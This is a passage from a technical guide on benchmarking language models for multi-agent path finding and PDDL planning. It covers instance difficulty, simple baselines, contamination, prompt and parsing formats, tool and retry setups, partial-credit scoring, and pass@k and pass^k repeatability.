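Optimal MAPF solvers can handle up to the low hundreds of agents, according to Combrink and colleagues, while solvers that accept worse plans can handle thousands. For large instances, the tester can store the cost S of the best known plan and a lower bound L on the cost of any valid plan. If a CBS run is stopped before it finishes, the lowest cost among its remaining nodes is such a bound. If S is 105 and L is 100, a model's plan with a cost of 110 is between 4.8% and 10% worse than the optimum.

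Shen and colleagues built a public website that records the best known plan for each MAPF benchmark problem, its cost, and the best lower bound claimed. The site runs every submitted plan through a checker, but it accepts lower bounds unchecked because there is no standard format for proving them. If a valid plan is later found with a cost below a claimed bound, the site deletes all bounds from the submission that made the claim.

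For problems written in PDDL, a classical planner can filter the problems and supply the reference plans. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* to build NL-PDDL-Bench, which tests models on translating tasks from plain English into PDDL. They started with generators for 23 domains in the style of the planning competitions and used fixed templates to turn each generated problem into English. A validator removed malformed files, and the planner Fast Downward then tried to solve the rest. About 460,000 of the about 1.707 million pairs of English text and PDDL remained, in 13 domains.

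A pair could drop out because it had no solution or because Fast Downward reached its resource limit. The remaining set therefore favours problems that suit this planner, and it can't be used to test whether a language model solves problems on which the planner fails. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, Fast Downward also used a greedy search, which stops at the first plan it finds, so the reference plans prove that a problem is solvable but may be longer than necessary.

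### What makes an instance hard

Adding agents to a route test does not necessarily make it harder, even though it creates more pairs that could collide. Two agents form one pair, and sixteen form 120. But if sixteen agents stand along the left wall of an empty hall, each in its own row, and each has to reach the right wall, their shortest routes never meet. All 120 pairs are then irrelevant, and the problem takes less coordination than the one with two agents in the corridor.

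A better measure is the *effective number of agents*, which is the size of the largest group left after a procedure called independence detection. The procedure puts each agent in its own group and plans for each group separately. If the plans of two groups conflict, it merges the groups and plans for them together, repeating this until no conflicts remain. The effective number is 1 in the hall and 2 in the corridor. The procedure can overestimate it, since other equally short routes might have avoided a conflict.

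When agents do interact, each additional one greatly increases the amount of search needed. Sharon and colleagues generated instances on an 8×8 grid in which all agents ended up in one group. A standard A* search over the agents' joint positions generated an average of 640 nodes for three agents and 92,321 for six.

Difficulty also depends on the map. Stern and colleagues ran an improved version of CBS on the MovingAI maps with a limit of 30 seconds per instance. The table shows their results for five maps of 32×32 cells, each with 25 lists of start-goal pairs.

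| Map | Instances solved | Most agents, worst list | Most agents, best list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1,190 | 12 | 81 |
| 10% of cells blocked | 1,027 | 15 | 68 |
| 20% of cells blocked | 862 | 15 | 46 |
| Rooms with narrow doors | 469 | 10 | 26 |
| Maze | 327 | 8 | 17 |

Obstacles reduce the number of solved instances, and narrow passages reduce it much more. The agents' starts and goals also make a large difference. On the same empty grid, the solver handled 81 agents with one list of starts and goals and only 12 with another, so the map and the agent count alone don't determine how hard an instance is.

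A tester can study one cause of difficulty at a time by holding the others fixed. SafeLog's *Benchmark maps and assignments for multi-agent path finding* contains 21 maps, all with the same 400 cells and 100 agents. Only the links between cells change, from a tree with no loops to a nearly complete grid. Sturtevant's maze maps vary the width of the corridors from 1 to 32 cells.

These solver results are an imperfect guide to what is hard for a language model, or even for another solver. CBS does well at bottlenecks, where a few bans settle who goes first, and badly in open spaces with many equally short routes that all conflict. In one of Sharon and colleagues' examples, CBS examines 54 states and A* only 8. It therefore makes sense to record each instance's number of agents, share of blocked cells, passage width and reference plan length, as well as the solver's running time. Another useful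 number is the optimal cost minus the sum of the individual shortest routes, which measures how much the agents delay each other. It is 0 in the hall and 2 in the corridor.

Plan length needs to be controlled separately from the number of objects because a model has to write out every step. NL-PDDL-Bench sets difficulty by the number of objects, in four levels from 1–10 to 31–40. The median plan length rises from 15 steps at the lowest level to 86.5 at the highest, but the levels overlap heavily. A quarter of the problems with 11–20 objects have reference plans of at least 91.5 steps, while a quarter of those with 31–40 objects have plans of about 30 steps or fewer. If a model did worse at the highest level, the cause could be longer plans, more objects to keep track of, or both. A tester can separate the two by comparing problems with similar plan lengths but different numbers of objects.

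### Baselines that expose easy sets

Before testing any model, the tester should run some very simple programs on the instances and pass their answers through the same checker. Three are especially useful:

- **A planner that ignores other agents.** This is just the first step of CBS. If it solves 40% of the instances, those 40% test only whether a model can find a route for one agent at a time. They can stay in the set as a warm-up, but their results should be reported separately. Since there are often several shortest routes, it is worth running this planner a few times with different random choices.
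- **A random walk.** In the corridor, where four of the 15,400 pairs of five-step routes are valid, a program that picks a pair at random succeeds once in 3,850 tries. If two agents instead stand in open space, each next to its goal, and each picks one of its five options at random, both arrive in one step with a probability of 1 in 25. The random walk should get as many attempts as the model.
- **An empty plan.** Every agent stays at its start. This succeeds only if all agents are already at their goals or, in PDDL, if the goal is true from the beginning. It also exposes bad partial scores, because agents that never move never collide.

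The comparison is only fair if the baselines work properly. *Reevaluation of Large Neighborhood Search for MAPF* (Tan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) re-tested solvers that repeatedly improve parts of an existing plan, including several that use machine learning to choose which part to change. Some earlier papers had reported baseline results that were wrong or too low. In the new comparison, simple hand-written rules did well, and the learned methods had no clear advantage.

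### Keeping the answers out of the training data

*Contamination* means that test problems, or their answers, were in a model's training data. The model may then recall a plan that it could not have found itself. MAPF benchmarks are particularly exposed because researchers want good solutions to be public. MAPF Tracker's *Call for Submissions* asks researchers to upload their computed plans, and Shen and colleagues' site lets anyone download the results. Public solutions are very useful for comparing solvers, but they make the original instances a poor choice for testing language models. Testers can still use the maps if they place new starts and goals on them.

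The main way to keep test problems new is to publish a generator instead of a fixed list of problems. A generator makes its random choices from a starting number called a *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same problems. The tester can keep the seeds secret until the models have answered, then publish them so that others can reproduce the test. The next test then needs new seeds.

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is a large test built this way. It has 44 tasks, from sorting numbers to Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, and 15 of them have 117 variations in total. For each instance, the program computes all correct solutions, skips the instance if there are none, and accepts any answer in the set. The test used 1,000 instances per variation for most models and 100 for proprietary models. Listing all solutions works for a small Sudoku. It is usually impossible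 for routes, because agents can add any number of waits to a valid plan, so a route test needs a checker instead.

BeyondBench also excludes instances whose answers would be too long for the model. Moving a tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Srivastava and colleagues allow about 12 tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) per move. Eight disks require 3,060 tokens and ten require 12,276, not counting any working-out. If the expected length exceeds 85% of the model's output limit, the program reduces the problem size by a fifth and tries again. This keeps models from failing because they run out of space, but two models with different limits may get problems of different sizes. Their scores are comparable only on the sizes that both received.

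Srivastava and colleagues argue that BeyondBench resists contamination because each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible instances. They assume that a training set contains fewer than 10¹² of these, so a randomly generated instance has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in it. This argument covers only exact repeats. A Tower of Hanoi problem with different letters on its pegs counts as a new instance, but a model that has memorised the standard solution only needs to change the letters. Srivastava and colleagues regard learning a general method from similar problems as real learning, which is reasonable if the test is meant to show whether a model can carry out a known procedure, but is a problem if it is meant to show that the model can work out a method for itself. They also used seed 42 in all experiments, so anyone with the code can regenerate the instances they used.

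Models that score above 90% on GSM8K, a fixed set of school maths problems, scored about 50% on BeyondBench's generated tasks. Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed tests overstate ability, but the two sets contain different kinds of problems, so memorised answers are only one possible explanation for the gap. A better comparison would use one generator and compare scores on problems that have been public for years with scores on new problems of the same difficulty.

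Renaming symbols is an easier remedy. In PDDL, the tester can replace names such as `truck` and `drive` with meaningless words throughout the problem. On a grid, the tester can mirror the map or renumber the agents. Applying the same change to the stored reference plan gives a plan for the new instance, so the tester doesn't have to solve it again. Renaming has sharply lowered some models' scores in tests on formally specified planning. A drop does not prove contamination, because meaningful names also help a model that has never seen the problem. The word "truck", for example, suggests that the object can move and carry things. Fresh instances with ordinary names avoid this ambiguity, so a careful test uses both fresh and renamed instances.

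## The prompt, the answer format and the help a model is allowed

A language model receives each instance as a prompt, and the checker receives only what another program extracts from the model's reply. Scores depend on how the prompt is written, how the answer is extracted and any help the model gets in between, so two tests with the same instances and checker can give very different results.

### Describing the map

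Here is the corridor with the side bay again, in three common text formats:

```
Characters    # . # #
              A . . B

Obstacles     width 4, height 2, blocked: (0,1), (2,1), (3,1)

Neighbours    (0,0): (1,0)
              (1,0): (0,0), (2,0), (1,1)
              (2,0): (1,0), (3,0)
              (3,0): (2,0)
              (1,1): (1,0)
```

The character map is the easiest format for people to read, but it may not be for a language model, which processes text in tokens that can each cover several characters. Without spaces between characters, the two walls on the right might form a single token. Even with spaces, the model has to count to work out a cell's coordinates. The obstacle list gives coordinates directly, but the model has to infer which cells are free and which are adjacent.

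The neighbour list contains every legal move, so the model can avoid walls and map edges by picking from the list. It therefore suits tests of coordination between agents but is a poor choice for testing whether a model can read a map. The list is also long. On a 32×32 grid with 20% of the cells blocked, it has about 819 entries, most with three or four neighbours, while the character map has 1,024 symbols and the obstacle list has about 205 coordinate pairs.

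Khatana and colleagues compared two descriptions of a road network in their tests on driving. When the prompt listed each point's neighbours, the model consistently produced routes that followed the roads. When the prompt gave the points' coordinates instead, the model sometimes found shorter routes but more often named points that were invalid or off the map. But coordinates alone don't show which points the roads connect, so the prompts differed in content as well as format. Chen, Koenig and Dilkina also varied the map description in their tests on multi-agent routes.

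A planning test that includes an image also tests vision. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-32B a set of path puzzles as text, and the model solved 10.2%. When they added a picture of each puzzle, its score fell to 2.8%. People who worked from the same pictures solved 98%. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that the model could not connect the picture with the text and had trouble locating cells in the grid.

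Some tests deliberately use images. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) built RuleMaze for *Rule-Compliant Visual Spatial Planning for Multimodal Large Language Models*. It gives the model a picture of a maze and a written rule such as "In an orange cell, the next move must be up". A model that breaks the rule may have ignored it or mistaken the cell's colour, and a tester can't tell which from the list of moves. The tester can separate the two causes by first asking the model to write out the map and comparing that text with the real one.

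The prompt must also state which corner is (0,0), whether the first number is the column or the row, and in which direction each number grows. If many plans fail, it is worth checking them again with the axes swapped or flipped. If they then pass, the model could plan but used the wrong coordinate convention.

A complete prompt for the corridor could look like this:

```
Plan routes for two robots on a grid 4 cells wide and 2 cells high.
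A cell is written [x, y]. [0, 0] is the bottom left corner.
x grows to the right and y grows upwards.
Blocked cells: [0, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1].
Robot A starts at [0, 0] and must end at [3, 0].
Robot B starts at [3, 0] and must end at [0, 0].
At each time step, every robot waits or moves one cell up, down,
left or right.
Two robots must never be in the same cell at the same time step.
Two robots must never exchange cells in one time step.
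After its last move, a robot stays in its cell and blocks it.
Any plan that follows these rules counts. It need not be the shortest.
End your answer with one line in this format, listing every cell
from time step 0:
{"A": [[0, 0], ...], "B": [[3, 0], ...]}
```

Each rule in the prompt matches one in the checker. The answer lists cells instead of directions, so the checker never has to interpret "up". The prompt contains no solved example. An example would make the format clearer, but one that showed a robot stepping aside into a bay would also reveal the idea that the instance tests.

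### Reading the answer

The last line of that prompt is an instruction to answer in JSON, a standard text format for structured data that programs in nearly every programming language can read. A program called a *parser* finds the line of JSON in the reply and turns it into routes for the checker.

If a reply contains more than one answer line, the parser should read the last one. Models often write a plan and then correct it, so the first plan may not be the final answer. The parser should ignore harmless differences such as extra spaces, but it should not repair the plan. If a route jumps from (0,0) to (2,0) and the parser fills in (1,0), the model gets credit for a step it left out.

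Every reply then falls into one of four groups:

- **Cut off:** the model reached its output limit before it finished. Most model interfaces report why the output stopped. The program should look at this before it parses anything, because an unfinished reply can still contain an abandoned draft in the right format.
- **Unreadable:** the reply is complete, but the parser finds no plan in it.
- **Invalid:** the parser finds a plan and the checker rejects it. The program should also record which rule the plan broke.
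- **Valid:** the checker accepts the plan.

Suppose two models each solve 40 of 100 instances. The first produces 55 invalid plans and 5 unreadable replies. The second produces 5 invalid plans and 15 unreadable replies, and reaches the output limit before finishing the other 40. A higher limit might greatly improve the second model's score but would not help the first.

A strict parser, like a faulty checker, can reject correct plans, so someone should read a sample of the replies it couldn't parse. If they contain obviously correct plans, the tester can relax the parser, but must then regrade every model's replies with the new version. Some interfaces can force a model's output into a given JSON structure. This prevents most parsing failures, but the test report should mention it, because a model may score lower without it.

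Format problems can even reverse a ranking. In tests by Kaesberg and colleagues, the Qwen 3 model with 14 billion parameters solved 12.6% of the puzzles and the one with 32 billion only 5.2% when they had to write a full path at once. When they chose one move at a time from a list of legal moves, the larger model solved 10.6%, more than the smaller one. Kaesberg and colleagues think the larger model probably made more formatting errors in its full paths. However, their category of formatting errors is broad. It includes disconnected lines and paths that cross themselves, which the list of legal moves prevents but which are readable answers that break a rule. Separate counts of unreadable and rule-breaking answers would show how much of the gap was due to format.

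### Levels of help

The table lists six ways to run a planning test, from the least help to the most.

| Level of help | What the model writes | What other programs do | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complete answer | A full plan | Check it once | The model |
| One step at a time | The next move | Update the state, often list the legal moves | The model with a simulator |
| Correction | A plan, then new versions of it | Find errors and report them | The model with a checker |
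| Several models | Proposals and revisions | Pass on messages, detect conflicts | The team and its procedure |
| A solver as a tool | A description of the problem | Find the plan | The whole system |
| Writing a program | Source code | Run the code on each instance | The program, and the process that produced it |

No single level of help suits every purpose. A warehouse owner wants to know how well the whole system works and has no reason to forbid solvers, but a researcher who wants to know what a model can work out by itself needs the first level. Comparing scores from different levels can mislead readers, and so can reporting a system's score as the model's.

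Even when a model gives one complete answer, its score depends on the test settings. The most important setting is usually how much the model may write before it answers. When Kaesberg and colleagues had Qwen 3 32B give one move at a time, it solved 10.6% of the puzzles with extended reasoning and 2.2% without it.

### One step at a time

When a model plans step by step, a simulator carries out each move and returns the new situation. The model doesn't have to keep track of where everything is, and it can react to its own mistakes.

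Kaesberg and colleagues tested that expectation with Spatial-Gym, an environment built on 500 test puzzles. Each puzzle requires drawing a line along the edges of a grid, from a start to an end, without the line crossing itself. Symbols in the grid add rules. For example, the line must pass through every dot and must separate stones of different colours. Eight open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) attempted the puzzles in three ways, giving one complete path, one move at a time, or one move at a time with permission to undo moves. In the two step-by-step versions, the model got the current grid, its position and a list of legal moves at each step.

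The step-by-step format raised weaker models' scores by 2.3 to 5.4 percentage points but lowered those of the strongest. GPT-OSS 120B, the best model, solved 21.6% of the puzzles when it gave complete paths, 16.0% when it went step by step and 10.2% when it could also undo moves. OLMo 3.1 32B, the second best with complete paths, fell from 16.2% to 11.4% and then 9.6%.

Kaesberg and colleagues attribute the losses to the format: choosing single moves makes the model focus on the next move instead of the overall plan. They also mention contamination, because solutions memorised in one format are harder to use in another. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

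As a baseline, a program that picks legal moves at random reached the end of the puzzle in 31% of cases and solved 2.4%. A second baseline program, which takes the shortest path to the end and ignores the symbols, always reached the end and solved 6.4%. Reaching the end is therefore easy, and the symbols make the puzzles hard. Allowing models to undo moves helped them reach the end. GPT-OSS 120B did so in 94% of puzzles instead of 85%, but it solved fewer puzzles. Models that could undo moves tended to draw shorter paths, which Kaesberg and colleagues think pulled all scores towards the shortest-path program's 6.4%. Strong models took fewer of the detours that the symbols require. Some weak models gained 1.1 to 2.7 points, but that is only about 5 to 14 puzzles out of 500, and the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

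These results may not carry over to multi-agent routes. In Spatial-Gym, a line can get trapped so that undoing moves is the only way out, whereas MAPF agents that have gone the wrong way can walk back, which takes extra time steps. The tested models are also far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

A step-by-step test must also specify what information the model keeps from one step to the next. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup in November 2026 and 100% on an adapted one, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*; ARC Prize's *Results* also list the 100%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.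 The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it.

### Retries and checker messages

Retries with a reliable checker can greatly raise a system's success rate without making the model any better at planning. If a model has a 20% chance of producing a valid plan on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that ten tries all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At least one plan is therefore valid about 89% of the time, and the system can use the checker to pick it out and return it.

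This calculation depends on two assumptions, the first being that every instance has the same 20% chance of being solved on each try. If the model instead always solves one instance in five and never solves the others, it scores 20% after one try and still 20% after ten. If half of the instances have a 40% chance and the other half have none, ten tries bring the score to about 50%. A tester therefore has to measure the effect of retries because it can't be calculated from the average score.

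The other assumption is that the checker makes no mistakes. Suppose it accepts 5% of invalid plans. Each try then has a 20% chance of producing a valid plan that is accepted and a 4% chance of producing an invalid plan that is accepted. After up to ten tries, the system has delivered a valid plan in 78% of cases, an invalid one in 16%, and no plan in the remaining 6%. If the same checker also computes the score, the reported score is 94%. The problem gets worse on hard instances. If each try had only a 1% chance of producing a valid plan, about five out of six accepted plans would be invalid.

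When the system asks for another plan, it can also tell the model what was wrong with the last one. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) built a general design on this idea in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They argued that language models of the time could not reliably plan or check their own plans, but were good at suggesting candidates. In LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a plan, and outside programs called critics examine it. Some critics test hard requirements, as VAL does for PDDL problems. Others assess style or preference, and a language model may fill this role. If any critic finds a problem, a controller program collects the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

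The system returns a plan only after every hard critic has accepted it. If those critics are correct, the system never returns an invalid plan, though it may return no plan. Whether it finds a valid plan depends on the model, because the critics can only select from the plans the model generates.

Kambhampati and colleagues reported early results from a system in which GPT-4 received VAL's feedback on its plans for up to 15 rounds. The system solved 82% of problems about stacking blocks and 70% of delivery problems. When meaningless names replaced the usual words in the block problems, it solved only about 10%, because GPT-4 rarely produced a plausible plan. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the design remains common.

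The 82% does not by itself show that the objections helped. Fifteen independent tries, each with an 11% chance of success, would reach the same score without any objections. To measure what the objections contribute, a tester has to give the same model the same number of tries and tell it only that the last plan was wrong. Feedback can also make a model do worse than it would by starting over, for instance if the model keeps patching a plan it should discard.

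The test should also limit what the checker's messages can contain. In the corridor example, "A and B exchange cells between time steps 1 and 2" reports a broken rule, but "Let A wait in the bay" gives the model part of the solution, which means the checker has done some of the planning.

### Several models proposing and revising

Khatana and colleagues compared one language model that planned for two vehicles with two models that planned for one vehicle each. Each vehicle had to visit two, five or nine places on a shared road network, in any order, and return to its start. The language models chose the sequence of points on the network, and a conventional route planner turned each sequence into an exact path. A collision checker then predicted where both vehicles would be at each moment.

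If the vehicles came too close, the checker sent one of the models the place and time of the conflict. That model planned a new route while the other vehicle kept its own, and this repeated until the checker predicted no more conflicts. The models never negotiated with each other in words. This differs from debate in *MASTraceBench*, where models comment on each other's proposals.

Keeping one route fixed can prevent a new conflict. In the corridor, if both robots were told of their conflict and both replanned, they might both head for the bay and collide there. But a fixed route can also make a solvable problem impossible. If B's goal is (2,0), as in the earlier variant, and B keeps its one-step route, A can never get past, however often its model replans. The system therefore has to be able to send the message to B instead.

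With few places to visit, the single model needed less planning time than the pair of models. As the number of places grew, the difference shrank and collision-free trips became harder to achieve. Khatana and colleagues take the smaller difference as a sign that dividing the work helps on larger tasks, but their evidence is limited. Their three main measures were planning time in successful trials, route length in successful trials, and planning time in all trials. None of these is the success rate, and a method that succeeds only on the easiest trials can score well on the first two. The time reported for the pair is also the average of the two models' times, so it understates the total computation.

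The method was also tried on small drones, two in simulation and one in a real room. Because the real flight used only one drone, it tested navigation around obstacles but not coordination.

The results measure the combined performance of the language models, route planner and collision checker. A fair test of whether a team of models helps would give a single model as many tries as the whole team gets. Three models that revise their plans over four rounds produce twelve plans. If a single model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, twelve tries with a reliable checker to pick out a correct plan would raise its chance to 93%.

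### Solvers and other tools

If a model can call a solver such as conflict-based search, it no longer needs to find routes itself. It only has to recognise the problem, write the map, starts and goals in the solver's format, and copy out the result. A failure then points to a translation error or to the limits of the solver. This is often the best arrangement for practical use, but even a score of 100% would not show whether the model could plan the routes without the solver.

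Some tools take over only part of the problem. RuleMaze trained models to use three kinds of tools: some read the maze image, some carry out moves, and some check whether a path obeys the written rule. The model still has to decide what to try and when to call each tool. Models with these tools followed the rules much better than models that planned in text alone. The improvement should be credited to the model and tools together, since the tools did some of the image reading and all of the rule checking.

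A language model helped build the rule-checking tools by translating each written rule into a logical formula and then into a short program. Of these programs, 93.3% were correct. The researchers inspected all of them by hand before using them. Without that step, false accepts and false rejects would have affected both the help the models received and their scores.

Testers should state which tools the model could use, or that it had none. Some chat products run code in the background, so a tester who uses one may be measuring a solver without knowing it. ARC Prize keeps tools, including code execution, off by default and declares any that it turns on.

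### Writing a program instead of a plan

A model can also write a program meant to solve every instance of a problem, which then runs without the model's help. The test can therefore include very large instances, because the model doesn't have to write out each robot's moves. But a single bug can make the program fail on every map with a certain feature, so a hundred results from one program give less information about the model than results from a hundred separately written plans.

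Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, used this approach on problems from the League of Robot Runners, an international programming competition. Each robot gets a new task as soon as it completes the last one, and the score is the number of tasks completed in a fixed number of time steps. A 90-degree turn takes one step, and the program has one second per step to decide what all the robots do.

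OpenAI's coding agent Codex Astra started from existing algorithms, including the planner that won the 2023 competition. It repeatedly changed the code, ran simulations and looked for the cause of delays, while people set the goals and gave occasional directions. Each new version had to pass automatic tests for collisions, deadlocks and running time before its score counted. Early versions completed only 54 tasks on the most crowded instance because the robots blocked each other and the planner ran out of time. Letting robots turn towards their next move while they waited raised this to about 2,400, and trying out possible moves in short simulations brought it above 4,000. Codex Astra's search took 42.3 hours and cost about $700.

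Eder and colleagues then ran the final program against the top two entries from 2024 on the same hardware, eight times per instance.

| Robots | Time steps | Tasks completed, better 2024 entry | Tasks completed, new program | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 687.1 | 736.8 | 7.2% |
| 200 | 600 | 1,219.1 | 1,356.9 | 11.3% |
| 400 | 800 | 2,384.1 | 2,647.5 | 11.1% |
| 700 | 1,000 | 2,610.8 | 2,790.1 | 6.9% |
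| 800 | 2,000 | 3,150.5 | 4,253.3 | 35.0% |

All five instances use one map with 819 free cells, so the 800 robots in the last one leave only 19 cells empty. A gain of 35% under those conditions is impressive, and it held in all eight runs, where the new program's worst result was 4,170 tasks. But the agent had developed the program on the same five instances. The competition entries were also tuned to particular maps, so the comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the lead would be on other maps. On a new map of the same size, the program came within 3.9% of its earlier results after further tuning, but Eder and colleagues did not run the 2024 entries there.

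In a second project, Eder and colleagues had coding agents develop a program for simulated warehouses of the logistics company KNAPP, where robots have real dimensions and move at different speeds. In the largest warehouse, with 65 robots, the program completed 775 orders per hour, compared with 488 for the company's tuned software, a gain of 58.9%. The program also did better in five other warehouses, but the company had not tuned its software for those. Developing the program took 177.8 hours and cost about $4,800.

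The warehouse program comes with a proof that robots never collide and that every order is eventually completed unless someone withdraws or replaces it. The proof assumes, among other things, that every movement finishes in finite time and that the program's safety checks contain no bugs. The proof works because the program allows a movement only if it has a plan for returning all robots to a set of safe positions afterwards.

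No language model runs while these programs direct the robots. The results are strong evidence that coding agents, with human direction and a good simulator, can improve on expert-written planning software. They don't show whether the same model could write valid routes for 800 robots, or even eight, in a single answer.

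## Turning checks into scores and measuring repeatability

The simplest score is the share of instances the model solves with a fully valid plan. Planning researchers often report the number of solved instances instead, called *coverage*. Corrêa and colleagues, for example, gave each system 360 PDDL tasks and counted a task only if VAL accepted the whole plan. This strict score suits most practical purposes, since a set of warehouse routes with a collision in it is unusable. But a plan that fails at the last step scores zero, the same as an empty reply.

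### Partial credit

Suppose a plan for three robots brings two of them to their goals without breaking a rule, but the third stops one cell short. The strict score is 0, and the share of robots that arrive is 66.7%. In MASTraceBench, Li and colleagues use the share of arrivals to see whether discussion between models improves a plan that is still wrong.

The two scores can differ widely. If each of ten robots has an independent 95% chance of arriving, the average share of arrivals is 95%, but all ten arrive only 60% of the time. The share of arrivals can also be high when robots collide. In the corridor, the direct routes score 100% despite the swap. A tester can prevent this by giving credit only to robots whose routes break no rule, which lowers the score to 0.

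A plan can also be scored by the share of constraints it meets, but a plan in which no robot moves obeys seven of the checker's eight rules and scores 87.5%. Scores can be even higher if each pair of robots at each time step counts as a separate check. Twenty robots and fifty time steps give 9,500 checks, so a plan with one collision scores 99.99%.

A third option is to count the steps before the first error. On the direct routes in the corridor, the first step is legal and the second is a swap, so the score is one step out of three. This score helps show how long a model keeps track of the situation. However, a plan in which the robots just wait for forty steps also scores forty, and a plan that obeys every rule but ends in the wrong place has no first error to count to.

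For a single agent, a tester can measure how far from the goal it ends up. *LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) asks models to steer one agent across a grid full of obstacles and to write the whole plan in one answer. Claude Opus 4.6's plans ended an average of 2.4 cells from the target. The 77% of plans that succeeded count as 0 in that average, so the failed plans ended roughly 10 cells away on average.

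Partial scores are most useful for comparing weak models, whose strict scores may all be close to zero, and for working out why plans fail. They shouldn't replace the strict score.

### Plan quality and the selection effect

The quality of a valid plan is usually measured as its makespan or sum of costs divided by the best possible value. Under the ordinary rules, the best plan for the corridor has a makespan of 5 and a sum of costs of 8. The slower plan, which has no following conflicts, has 7 and 11, so its ratios are 1.4 and about 1.38.

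Dividing by a lower bound instead makes plans look worse than they are. Chen and colleagues divided the makespan by the longest of the agents' individual shortest routes and got an average of 1.5 on the instances GPT-4 solved. In the corridor, this bound is 3 but the best plan has a makespan of 5, so even that plan has a ratio of 1.67. An average of 1.5 therefore doesn't mean the plans took 50% longer than necessary.

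Malek and colleagues divide the length of a reference plan by the length of the model's plan, so that 1 is best and inefficient plans approach 0. This prevents one extremely long plan from dominating the average. On problems where the reference plan had at most eleven actions, Qwen2.5-72B sometimes wrote 4,092 and happened to reach the goal partway through. The usual ratio, which divides the model's plan length by the reference length, would be at least 372 for each of these plans.

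The ratio and its inverse are defined only for solved instances, which creates a *selection effect*. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard instances. Model X solves only the easy ones, all optimally, so its average ratio is 1.0. Model Y also solves the easy ones optimally, and it solves all the hard ones with plans 40% longer than necessary. Y's average is 1.2, which makes it look like the worse planner, even though it matched X on the easy instances and also solved the 50 hard ones.

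The same effect shows up in LLM-BabyBench. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 99.6% on the smallest grids to 60.8% on the largest, while the efficiency of its successful plans fell only from 0.96 to 0.93. Malek and colleagues found a likely reason in the model's written working. It tries routes of two straight lines with one turn and shifts them slightly if something is in the way. Such a route is either nearly optimal or blocked, so the model's valid plans are almost bound to be efficient.

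One remedy is to compare quality only on instances that both models solved, which is fair but leaves out most of the hard instances. Another is to give each unsolved instance a score of 0 and each solved instance the optimal cost divided by the plan's cost. Model X then scores 0.50 and model Y scores 0.86. Claude Opus 4.6's score on this measure falls from 0.96 on the smallest grids to 0.57 on the largest.

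### At least once and every time

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may solve an instance on one run and fail it on the next. Two measures describe this variation. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, and it became common in tests of code generation. *pass^k* is the probability that all k tries succeed, and it comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer service agents.

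If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ  and  pass^k = pᵏ

A model that solves an instance 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of solving it eight times in a row. For a system that checks plans and retries after a failure, the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every plan goes straight to robots, the relevant measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

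In practice, p is unknown, and the tester has only C successes in N runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out the standard estimates, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − C, k) / C(N, k)  and  pass^k ≈ C(C, k) / C(N, k)

The second formula gives the chance that k different runs, picked at random from those observed, all succeed. With 18 successes in 20 runs and k = 8, this is 35%. Calculating 0.9⁸ instead gives 43%, which is too high on average because it treats the eight runs as drawn with replacement and so can count the same success more than once.

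As with retries, testers can't calculate pass^k from the average success rate alone, so they should calculate it for each instance and then average the results. Claude Opus 5 had an average success rate of 66.5% on a set of business tasks. Raising that average to the 20th power gives about 0.03%, but the model's measured pass^20 was 47.5% because it solved nearly half of the tasks every time.

### What repeated runs have found

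*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measures repeatability on Thinkingbox, a set of 507 tasks such as changing a hotel booking or processing a refund. Each model attempted every task 20 times, and after each attempt a program checked whether the company's records had changed in exactly the right way. Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4%, only 9 points below Claude Opus 5. But its pass^20, the share of tasks solved in all 20 attempts, was 17.6%, which is 30 points below Claude Opus 5. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% every time. Some of this variation may come from the simulated customer, whose replies can differ between runs.

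Malek and colleagues' grid tests don't have that complication, since the prompt is identical each time. They gave each model 320 instances three times.

| Model | Average success | Solved 3 times | 2 times | Once | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.2% | 67.2% | 11.2% | 7.5% | 14.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 74.9% | 51.6% | 26.6% | 16.9% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9% | 57.2% | 13.8% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
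| GPT-5.4 | 31.6% | 17.5% | 11.6% | 19.1% | 51.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 have almost the same average, but Claude Opus 4.6 tends to solve an instance every time or never. Kimi-K2.5 solved 95% of the instances at least once, so it would gain much more from retries with a checker. However, 28 of Kimi-K2.5's 960 replies never arrived and were counted as failures. If all 28 had contained valid plans, Kimi-K2.5 would have had the higher average.

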